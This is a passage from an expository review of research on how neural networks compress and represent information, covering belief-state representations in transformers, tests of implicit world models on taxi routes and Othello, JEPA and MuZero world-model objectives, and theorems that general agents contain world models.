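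None of these correlations shows that compression makes a model better. Models in the same family share data and training methods, so there are fewer than 47 independent cases, and better training data could improve both the ratio and the scores. Conklin and colleagues did not train models that differed only in how much they compressed. Goldfeld and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind by constraining the weights of a tiny network, and the network that compressed less did slightly better.

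### Good answers from a copy of the input

A network can also perform perfectly without discarding anything, since a complete copy of the input is always sufficient. Good performance is therefore evidence that a representation is sufficient, but not that it is minimal.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, tested for both. In one task, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond noisily to the same stimulus, and a network has to estimate the stimulus from their responses. Response strength varies, so the network should rely more on whichever group is more informative at the time. It needs only the *posterior* from the 100 inputs, which is the probability of each possible stimulus given the responses.

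In 2017, Orhan and Ma trained a network on this task, froze its hidden layer and connected that layer to a larger network with a third group of neurons. The larger network combined all three groups almost perfectly, which seemed to show that the hidden layer represented the posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" layer, which only passes on its inputs, would do equally well.

Their test, the *functional information bottleneck*, trains two more networks on the hidden layer, one to recover the posterior and the other to recover the original inputs. If the layer is close to minimal, only the first should succeed. Both succeeded on the trained networks, and the inputs were about as easy to recover from them as from the copycat.

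The hidden layer had 200 units for 100 inputs, so nothing forced it to compress. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also trained networks with only 13 hidden units to track a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements. These networks lost much of the older data but still kept more than the best possible method needs, and they represented the posterior less accurately than the copycat did. Reducing the hidden layer to five units did not make its representation minimal either.

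Compression sometimes removed information that the networks should have kept. In the task with two groups of neurons, networks trained only on weak responses encoded an accurate posterior early in training. With more training, they lost information about the inputs and represented every estimate as equally uncertain.

The evidence against minimality is strong for these networks, because recovering the inputs proves that the networks still hold that information. A failed attempt would have been less conclusive, since the recovering network might have been too weak. But the tasks, which Kalburge and Lengyel chose because the correct posterior is known, are much simpler than recognising photographs or predicting text.

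They add that keeping information the current task does not need can be sensible if it might matter for a later task. A network could store it in a form that the next layer can easily ignore.

### The cost of forgetting

One such later task is detecting inputs unlike the training data. A classifier trained only on images of colon tissue doesn't have to record that an image shows tissue, because all its training images do. It may therefore give a confident diagnosis for a picture of a handwritten digit.

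In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for an ideal learner. They assume all the training data come from one domain, and that the features that identify the domain are independent of those that determine the label. Under these assumptions, a representation that keeps all the information about the label and minimises the bottleneck objective holds no information about the domain features, because storing them would increase I(X;Z) without increasing I(Z;Y).

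The experiments are more informative than the proof because ordinary training does not have to reach this ideal, as Kalburge and Lengyel's networks show. The theorem also covers only the training distribution, so it doesn't determine how a network will treat images unlike any it has seen.

Yang and colleagues used 11 collections of images, each from a single domain, such as tissue, satellite photographs or playing cards. They trained classifiers on two thirds of the classes in each, then tested whether various detectors could recognise images from the remaining classes and images from other domains.

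The table shows results for DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, before and after further training on one domain. The figures are false-positive rates, averaged over ten collections, at a threshold where the true-positive rate is 95 per cent, so 0 is perfect and 95 is no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues left out the collection of rocks, which contained odd images such as a marble countertop.

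| Detector | Foreign domains (%) | New classes, same domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, distance to similar training images | 0.9 | 79.7 |
| Retrained network, distance to similar training images | 25.4 | 61.9 |
| Retrained network, distance adjusted for the spread of each class | 18.5 | 62.5 |
| Retrained network, confidence in its chosen label | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| Original network as a filter, then retrained network | 3.2 | 65.2 |

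The first two rows show that specialising the network through retraining made new classes easier to recognise but foreign images much harder. With another network, trained on colon tissue, the confidence method scored 96 per cent on pictures of textures, which is no better than guessing.

However, changing only the detector lowered the retrained DINOv2's error on foreign images from 43.0 to 18.5 per cent, so the network still held some domain information that the confidence method did not use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this information directly, and that a poor detector can fail even when plenty of it remains.

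Their remedy, shown in the last row, is to keep a copy of the original network. The copy rejects images that are far from all the training images and passes the rest to a detector based on the retrained network. This requires running two networks, but it nearly restores the original's ability to spot foreign images, with only a small loss in recognising new classes.

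## Do trained networks keep the distinctions that prediction needs?

A network can still predict well if it keeps distinctions it doesn't need, but it will make avoidable errors if it merges histories with different futures. This risk seems greatest when training rewards only next-symbol prediction, because two histories can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones.

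In the earlier sequence 001001…, for example, a 0 comes next both after a 1 and after the first 0 of a pair, but the symbol after that differs. A recurrent network carries only a summary of fixed size from one symbol to the next. If it merges these two histories, its forecast of that later symbol gets worse, so training penalises the merger one step later. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, has access to the whole history at every step. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that accurate next-symbol forecasts therefore don't guarantee that its internal vector at each step holds everything needed to predict the rest, so experiments have to test whether it does.

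### An ideal observer's beliefs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*, in which an unseen state changes at random and each change produces a visible symbol. An ideal observer who knows the rules keeps a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the observer's *belief state*, and it determines the forecast for the whole future. If b is the current list and Tₓ(i,j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j while producing symbol x, the new list is

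b′ = bTₓ / (sum of the entries of bTₓ)

Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, both labelled A, B and C. Suppose the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15, and the symbol matches the new state with probability 0.6. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A gives state A a probability of 0.6. A second A would raise this to 0.73, while a B would lower it to 0.32. All the beliefs an observer could reach form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle.

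The transformer received only the symbols. For each history, Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in its last layer and used linear regression to estimate the ideal observer's beliefs from them. The estimates reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. The fractal emerged gradually as the transformer was trained. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the regression placed every history near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't create the fractal by itself.

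Mess3 can't settle the question, however, because its next-symbol probabilities already determine the belief. A better test was the process from the bottleneck section that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when they differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol forecasts. Distances between these states inside the network closely followed the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed those between the next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that the next forecast did not need. The regression failed on each layer alone and worked only on all the layers together, so these distinctions were spread across layers.

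These processes have at most five hidden states. The regression also shows only that the beliefs are present in the network, not that the network uses them.

### Adding up evidence in parallel

An ideal observer updates one belief after another, but a transformer's *attention* step processes all positions at once, adding up weighted contributions from earlier symbols. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers handle Mess3. The attention step computes approximately

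P(state) + Σ [P(state | one earlier symbol) − P(state)]

with one correction for each symbol so far. Older symbols count for less because the state may have changed since. With the probabilities above, each correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step.

The sum treats each symbol as if it were the only evidence, so it can be wrong. After a long run of As, it gives state A a probability of 0.93 instead of the correct 0.82. The next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, adjusts these rough estimates so that they are nearly correct.

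On this account, if the hidden state is less likely to stay the same than to change to either of the other two, the corrections should alternate in sign from one step to the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single *attention head*, which computes one set of weights, should not be enough. As predicted, networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

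*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) tests whether networks use such beliefs. Its sequences are made of groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. Each symbol is positive or negative, and each effect matches its cause with probability p. A positive effect therefore adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds that the cause is positive, and a negative effect subtracts the same amount. If p is 0.8, two positive effects make a positive cause 16 times as likely as a negative one, while a positive and a negative effect cancel out.

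Researchers trained 45 networks of 4,051 parameters on three sets of symbols with different values of p. For one set, they never trained the networks to predict the cause from both effects. The networks' errors in these new cases were about ten times their average error, but far below those of a random baseline. Altering the belief inside a network changed its predictions as Bayes' rule requires, so the belief affects the output, at least in these tiny networks.

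### Ordinary text and larger models

A belief about many variables at once could need far more numbers than a network has. Ten independent variables with three values each have 59,049 possible combinations. But if the beliefs about the variables are independent too, two numbers per variable are enough, or 20 in all. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) makes this argument, and transformers trained on several hidden processes at once seem to keep a separate belief about each. The paper calls this the factored world hypothesis.

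*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions at each token. From one token to the next, the direction usually stayed the same, and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone.

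A regression on this network recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the direction with an R² of 0.49. Its best guess was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer, which had access to the model that generated the text. Most of the R² didn't depend on the ring, since a network trained on text whose direction jumped at random reached 0.41. But only the first network's average vectors for the eight directions partly formed a ring, and the true order fitted them better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

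The evidence is thinner for existing language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of features whose shape could reflect belief states. It presents them as preliminary evidence, because features can form such a shape without carrying extra information about what comes next. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) mapped how pretrained models represent their changing estimates, but so far only for numerical data.

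### Which histories allow the same continuations?

Another approach tests a network's predictions rather than its internal vectors. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) based two tests on the *Myhill-Nerode theorem* of the 1950s, which concerns finite automata. These have a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the smallest automaton for a given set of allowed sequences, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. These states resemble predictive states, but they depend only on which futures are possible, not on how probable each one is.

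Suppose a lift starts on the first of four floors and moves one floor at a time. It can go up or down from both floor 2 and floor 3, so the two floors allow the same next moves, but it can go up twice only from the lower one. In a building with 1,000 floors, a network that kept no record of the floor and always treated both moves as possible would be wrong only at the top and bottom. Near-perfect prediction of legal next moves is therefore weak evidence that a network tracks the state.

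*Sequence compression* tests whether a network allows the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state, such as "up" and "up, up, down". *Sequence distinction* tests whether it correctly allows some continuations after one history but not the other when the two histories end in different states, such as "up" and "up, up". A network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every move a probability above 1 per cent. In the compression test, a pair of histories fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations is a mismatch.

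Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi directions through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and tested two existing networks for the board game Othello. Each distinction score below is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network recognised. The last column shows how many routes or games stayed legal when a random legal move replaced the network's choice 10 per cent of the time.

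| Training data | Compression | Distinction | Legal without detours | Legal with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Taxi, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

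The random-walk network distinguished different states but often treated equivalent histories differently. When detours were introduced at 75 per cent of moves, only 74 per cent of its routes were legal. A map reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network was far from having recovered the real street map.

They found a similar gap in larger language models. GPT-4 solved all of their three-person seating puzzles, but scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures how often a model treats different clues as equivalent when they leave the same arrangements possible.

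### Learning a new task from a few examples

If a network has learned the right states, it should use them when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with an *inductive-bias probe* in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They gave each state a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled histories and examined the labels it guessed for other histories. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Guesses for two histories in the same state should match every time, while guesses for histories in different states should sometimes differ.

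A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The second score fell to 0.46 when the different boards had the same legal next moves. The network therefore tended to generalise as if such boards were the same, although their later legal moves can differ.

But a low score doesn't mean a network has learned little about the board. A transformer with no earlier training scored higher than the trained one on both measures, at 0.71 and 0.84. When both networks then learned to tell which player had more pieces, the trained one reached 96 per cent accuracy and the other reached 75 per cent.

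In the best-known result, a transformer predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different wrong law for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so the force did not depend on distance.

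Predicting an orbit doesn't require a law of force. One can fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Isaac Newton explained why orbits are ellipses. For a planet orbiting a known sun, the ellipse and the planet's place on it carry the same information as its position and velocity. A network could therefore keep every distinction needed for prediction in a form that makes the force hard to learn.

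Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence for this and a simpler problem. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated vector for each bin. Even after training, a linear map recovered positions from these vectors only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, which makes distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training examples. Transformers given a long stretch of the orbit fitted ellipses, while those given only the most recent positions represented forces.

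### A good map, used unreliably

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) re-examines the random-walk taxi network by looking at its internal vectors. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's location from these vectors at least 90 per cent of the time. In a further test, they recovered the correct next intersection for 89 per cent of moves. The network also used this map. When they replaced the location inside it with another, the network usually chose the right move for the new location.

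The network made errors because it lost track of the taxi's location. It represents thousands of intersections as vectors in only a few hundred dimensions, so the vectors overlap. When the signal for the true location is weak, the vector for another intersection can become stronger and cause an illegal turn. This happens most when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, a situation over 50 times as common in the tests as in training.

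Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. The network had located the taxi correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. Moving the destination further away, with the routes unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, so the score depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the journey is. The score still measures a real failure, because the network allows a continuation after one route and not the other, but an incoherent map does not cause that failure.

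The vectors were also grouped by legal moves. For 91 per cent of intersections, the vector was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal moves than to any other group's average. During training, the network seemed to learn these groups first and the individual intersections later. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves and still keep the members of a group apart. This could explain the Othello result, since a network that learns from a few examples is likely to generalise to states with similar vectors. The grouping also makes mistakes less harmful, because a network that confuses two intersections in the same group will often still choose a legal turn.

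### Possible moves and likely moves

The networks trained on shortest routes still did poorly in the reanalysis. By the same measure, only 13 per cent of intersections were reliably readable in one and 17 per cent in the other. Training had never required these networks to recover from a wrong turn, and the compression and distinction tests reach each intersection by random walks that are very unlike the training data.

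The Othello automaton records which moves are legal, but predicting human tournament games requires estimating which moves are likely. Two orders of play can reach the same board and still give different evidence about the players' skill. An ideal predictor might then give a weak move a probability of 2 per cent after one order and 0.5 per cent after the other, and so fail the compression test. A low score on tournament games therefore does not always mean that the network predicts badly, although the collapse after detours matters to anyone who wants the network to handle unusual positions.

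More training and an added objective both help. Teoh and colleagues trained a transformer on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. It scored 0.65 on compression, and 85 per cent of its routes were valid with detours at 75 per cent of moves. They then added a second task, predicting the network's next internal vector from the current vector and the next token. If a network does this perfectly and its next-token forecasts are correct, the current vector is enough to predict the whole future, because one can compute each later vector and forecast in turn. With this addition, the compression score rose to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95 per cent.

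Training a network to predict several tokens ahead also raised the share of valid routes to 95 per cent, but left compression at 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), however, reports better compression from that method on the same taxi data. The gains on ordinary text are small so far. Teoh and colleagues' method raised the average accuracy of language models with 1.3 billion parameters on standard benchmarks from 58.8 to at most 59.2 per cent.

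## Should a learned world model reconstruct its observations?

A robot that learned by predicting its next input, as language models do, would have to predict every pixel of its next camera image, including those showing the leaves on the trees. Designers of world models disagree about how much of this detail is worth predicting. In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) arranges world models along a spectrum, from those that reproduce whole observations to those that keep only what a task requires.

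### Three training objectives

In all three designs below, an encoder turns what the agent has observed into a list of numbers zₜ, the *latent state*. A predictor then estimates the next latent state from zₜ and the action aₜ.

The Dreamer family of models reconstructs its observations. Freed and colleagues give a version of its objective, in which training maximises the average of

log p(oₜ|zₜ) + log p(rₜ|zₜ,aₜ) + log [p(zₜ|zₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) / e(zₜ|history)]

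The first term favours accurate reconstruction of the observation oₜ, the second favours accurate prediction of the reward rₜ, and the third favours latent states zₜ that the predictor can predict well. Here e is the probability the encoder assigns to zₜ. Some models in this group predict image tokens instead of pixels.

In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts only its own representation of what comes next. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a model of this kind by minimising

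|f(zₜ,aₜ) − zₜ₊₁|² + λ G(z)

Here f is the predictor and G is a penalty, explained below, with a weight λ of 0.1.

MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, uses its model to imagine K steps ahead. Training minimises

Σ (error in reward + error in value + error in policy)

where the sum runs over the K steps. The targets are the real rewards, an estimate of the total reward still to come, and the share of a tree search that went to each action. The predicted latent state has no target of its own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

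The designs treat wall colour differently in the earlier example of a robot that opens doors between rooms. A model that reconstructs the camera image has to store the colour. MuZero doesn't need to store it unless it affects the reward. For a JEPA, it depends on whether the colour is predictable. The colour stays the same while the robot is in one room but is random in the next, so storing it causes prediction errors only when the robot goes through a door.

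### Why latent prediction can collapse

If an encoder gives every image the same latent state, the predictor can achieve zero error by always returning that state, but the model is useless. Reconstruction prevents this because a constant state can't reproduce different images. Predicting real rewards also prevents it in MuZero, provided that the rewards vary.

Several methods prevent JEPAs from collapsing. One computes the target zₜ₊₁ with a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first that training does not adjust directly. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) keeps this method, although Maes and colleagues note that nobody fully understands why it works. Other methods penalise latent numbers that vary too little or duplicate one another, or use an encoder trained on an earlier task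 and then frozen.

Maes and colleagues instead use the penalty G to make the latent states follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. They project the states onto 1,024 random directions and measure how far each set of projections departs from a normal distribution. This works because a distribution is fully determined by its projections onto all directions. If the latent states are all identical, their projections are far from normal and the penalty is large.

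The penalty ensures that the latent state varies, but not that it varies with anything useful.

### What each side can lose

Training a model to reconstruct its observations helps it retain details that a later task may need. If the robot can reconstruct the color of the walls from its latent state, it can adapt when its owner starts to reward waiting in red rooms. Reconstruction also provides a training signal when there are no rewards.

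This safeguard depends on the model having enough capacity. Pixel error weights every pixel equally, so a traffic light that fills a thousandth of the image gets only about a thousandth of the weight. In Freed and colleagues' driving example, a model gains as much from reproducing leaves as from reproducing traffic lights. A small model may therefore retain the leaves but not the traffic light. A JEPA can ignore leaves whose movements it can't predict.

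Latent prediction has a different weakness when several futures are possible. The single prediction that minimises squared error is their average, which may match none of them. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, gives the example of a fork in the road, where the average of going left and going right is hitting the wall. Huang's variational JEPA predicts a probability distribution over latent states, but the distribution used in the experiments has only one peak and can still blur two such futures together. Giakoumoglou and colleagues add a random variable to the predictor, so that it can predict either a pedestrian or a fire hydrant in a hidden part of a street scene.

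### When the distractor is predictable

Huang tested whether these models ignore irrelevant information. At each step, a model received 20 numbers that mixed a four-dimensional signal with a four-dimensional distractor. It could store only four numbers, so it couldn't keep both. The table shows how well a linear regression recovered each from the model's output, where 1 is perfect. These results are for the strongest distractor, which had about 1.7 times the variance of the signal.

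| What the model predicts | Signal (R²) | Distractor (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| The current observation | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The next observation | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The next latent state (ordinary JEPA) | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| A distribution over the next latent state (variational JEPA) | 0.87 | 0.25 |

Latent prediction clearly did better, but these figures come from one training run per model. Huang reports that the ordinary JEPA sometimes collapsed in other runs.

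The experiment also had only one kind of distractor, and the signal was easier to predict than the distractor. Suppose each latent number must have a variance of 1, roughly as the penalties against collapse require. Each value of the distractor has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, so the best linear prediction leaves an error of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. For the signal, the error is below 0.001. A model with room for four numbers therefore does best by storing the signal. If the distractor were more predictable than the signal, like a pendulum clock behind an erratically moving robot arm, the model would do best by storing the distractor.

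Huang also proves that a representation without the irrelevant part can score as well as one that includes it. But the proof counts a part as irrelevant only if it doesn't help to predict the next latent state. The proof therefore doesn't cover a predictable distractor, which does help if the encoder has stored it. Even where the proof applies, the two representations score equally, so prediction alone gives no reason to drop the irrelevant part.

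*CF-JEPA* (2026) reports a practical case of this failure. LeWorldModel failed even with the smallest number of moving distractors tested. Another model, which must also infer the agent's action, did better because a distractor holds no information about that action. But in a two-room task, its success rate fell from 98 per cent with two distractors to 46 per cent with 32. CF-JEPA separates what the agent can control from what it can't, and its success rate fell only from 95 to 82 per cent.

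### Replacing reconstruction in the same network

Controllability is an imperfect guide to relevance, since an agent may need to know about things it can't control, such as the location of a target. Freed and colleagues use reward instead, training their model, VIBES, to predict rewards and its own next latent state. A second network predicts that next state from the full history, and training penalises the model when the second network does better. The gap between the two is zero only if the current latent state contains everything in the history that helps to predict the next one.

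A complete copy of the history would also pass this test, so Freed and colleagues limit how much the latent state can hold by giving it a fixed length and adding a fixed amount of noise. This limit pushes the model to drop distractors.

They tested it on six simulated control tasks with changing colours, a moving camera and background videos. The test videos were not used in training. One comparison kept the VIBES network but trained it to reconstruct the image. The table shows average scores out of 1,000.

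| Model | All six tasks | Reaching a target | Running | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 489 | 574 |
| VIBES without the second network | 606 | 925 | 436 | 556 |
| VIBES network with reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 469 | 639 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 309 | 547 |

Reconstruction did much worse on average, and comparing the first and third rows is fair because the networks are alike. But reconstruction did about as well at running and walking, and Freed and colleagues don't know why.

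In the reaching task, VIBES kept the target's location, which affects rewards even though actions can't change it. It also seemed to merge situations that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target together, since the same movements solve both. Its partition was therefore coarser than a full list of positions and angles.

In Freed and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, the room behind the arm is a perfectly predictable distractor because it stays the same throughout an episode. To see whether the models stored the room, they took images from one episode and found the images from other episodes with the most similar latent states. In the cube-lifting task, 41 per cent of these matches showed the same room for DreamerV3 and 8 per cent for VIBES, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. Yet their scores on the task, 607 for DreamerV3 and 562 for VIBES, did not differ significantly.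 DreamerV3 had three times as many parameters, so it could apparently store the room and still do the task.

VIBES has to learn a new representation when the reward changes. A larger model that reconstructs its observations may not have to.

### Planning with predicted representations

LeWorldModel learns without rewards and can plan toward a goal given as an image. It encodes the goal, predicts the outcomes of many candidate action sequences, and picks the sequence whose predicted final latent state is closest to the encoded goal. After carrying out the first few actions, it plans again.

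Maes and colleagues' model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Its success rate on a block-pushing task was 18 per cent higher than the closest earlier method's. It also planned up to 48 times faster than a model built on the vision network DINOv2. With equal computing power, it did better than that model at pushing the block and at moving a cube with a robot arm. However, none of the methods compared reconstructs images, and the scenes had no added distractors.

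V-JEPA 2 (2025) applies latent prediction on a much larger scale. It learned from internet video, and Huang describes how adding a small action predictor then let it plan robot manipulation without training on the specific tasks.

Good latent prediction doesn't guarantee good planning. In *JEPA-x*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that because the encoder and predictor train together, they can settle on latent states that are easy to predict but only loosely follow the physics of the scene. They gave a JEPA the true positions of objects alongside images during training and required it to predict the future in both forms. When it then worked from images alone, its average success rate on a set of tabletop tasks was 78.2 per cent, up from 53.6.

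Training the network simply to output the positions made them easier to read from its latent states but hardly improved control. The right information was not enough, as with the network that predicted planets' orbits.

### What MuZero's model can evaluate

Grimm and colleagues linked MuZero's training to proper value equivalence, which requires a model to give the correct long-run value of each policy. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to this. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout.

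The models predicted rewards accurately a step or two ahead. Over longer horizons the errors grew, even for the policy that had produced the training data, and they were larger for action sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner can't find a better policy if its model gives that policy the wrong value.

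He and colleagues then let the agents plan without the learned policy or value estimates, so that the result would depend on the model alone. This unguided search partly worked in the pole task and failed completely in the other two, although the same search did well with a perfect model. Guidance from the learned policy helped, partly because it kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

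The tasks are small, and later versions of MuZero add other training signals. The results still show that training on rewards, values and policies can produce a model that is wrong for some policies. He and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reconstruct its observations might generalise better when data are scarce, because it has more to learn from, but they didn't test this.

### What a capable agent has to know

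The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent may need no internal model, because the world is its own best model. The *good regulator theorem* of 1970 seems to imply the opposite, that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem's "model" is only a fixed rule for choosing actions, which could be to do the same thing in every state.

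Two newer theorems are stronger. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that an agent that makes good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. For example, a storm forecaster who must stay accurate even after someone pushes the barometer's needle has to know that the needle doesn't cause storms. They consider decisions, such as classifying an image, that affect the payoff only directly, not through other variables.

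Good performance across this range of changes is a demanding assumption. Richens and colleagues themselves say that assuming good performance under interventions amounts to assuming that the agent has a causal model.

Their own theorem covers an agent that stays in one environment but can pursue many goals. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent sees in full. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal can require up to n steps in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible agent would. Its choices then determine every transition probability P to within

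√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof relies on giving the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how often pushing opens a stiff door. We could ask the agent to make either "the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pushes" or "it opens more than 30 times" come true, and see which it attempts. If we repeat this with numbers other than 30, we can infer the agent's estimate of the probability from where its choice switches, without looking inside the agent.

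With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and have almost no information about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need to learn the transition probabilities.

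They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't meet these conditions. MuZero's inaccurate model does not contradict the theorem, because each MuZero agent pursues only one goal.

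An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with a changed environment. For example, it can plan using the probability of each combination of air pressure and needle position without knowing which one causes the other. It needs to know which one causes the other only if something might break the link between them.

Neither theorem requires an agent to remember every detail it observes, because both take the list of states or variables as given. If all the robot's goals concern doors, for example, that list can leave out wall colour.
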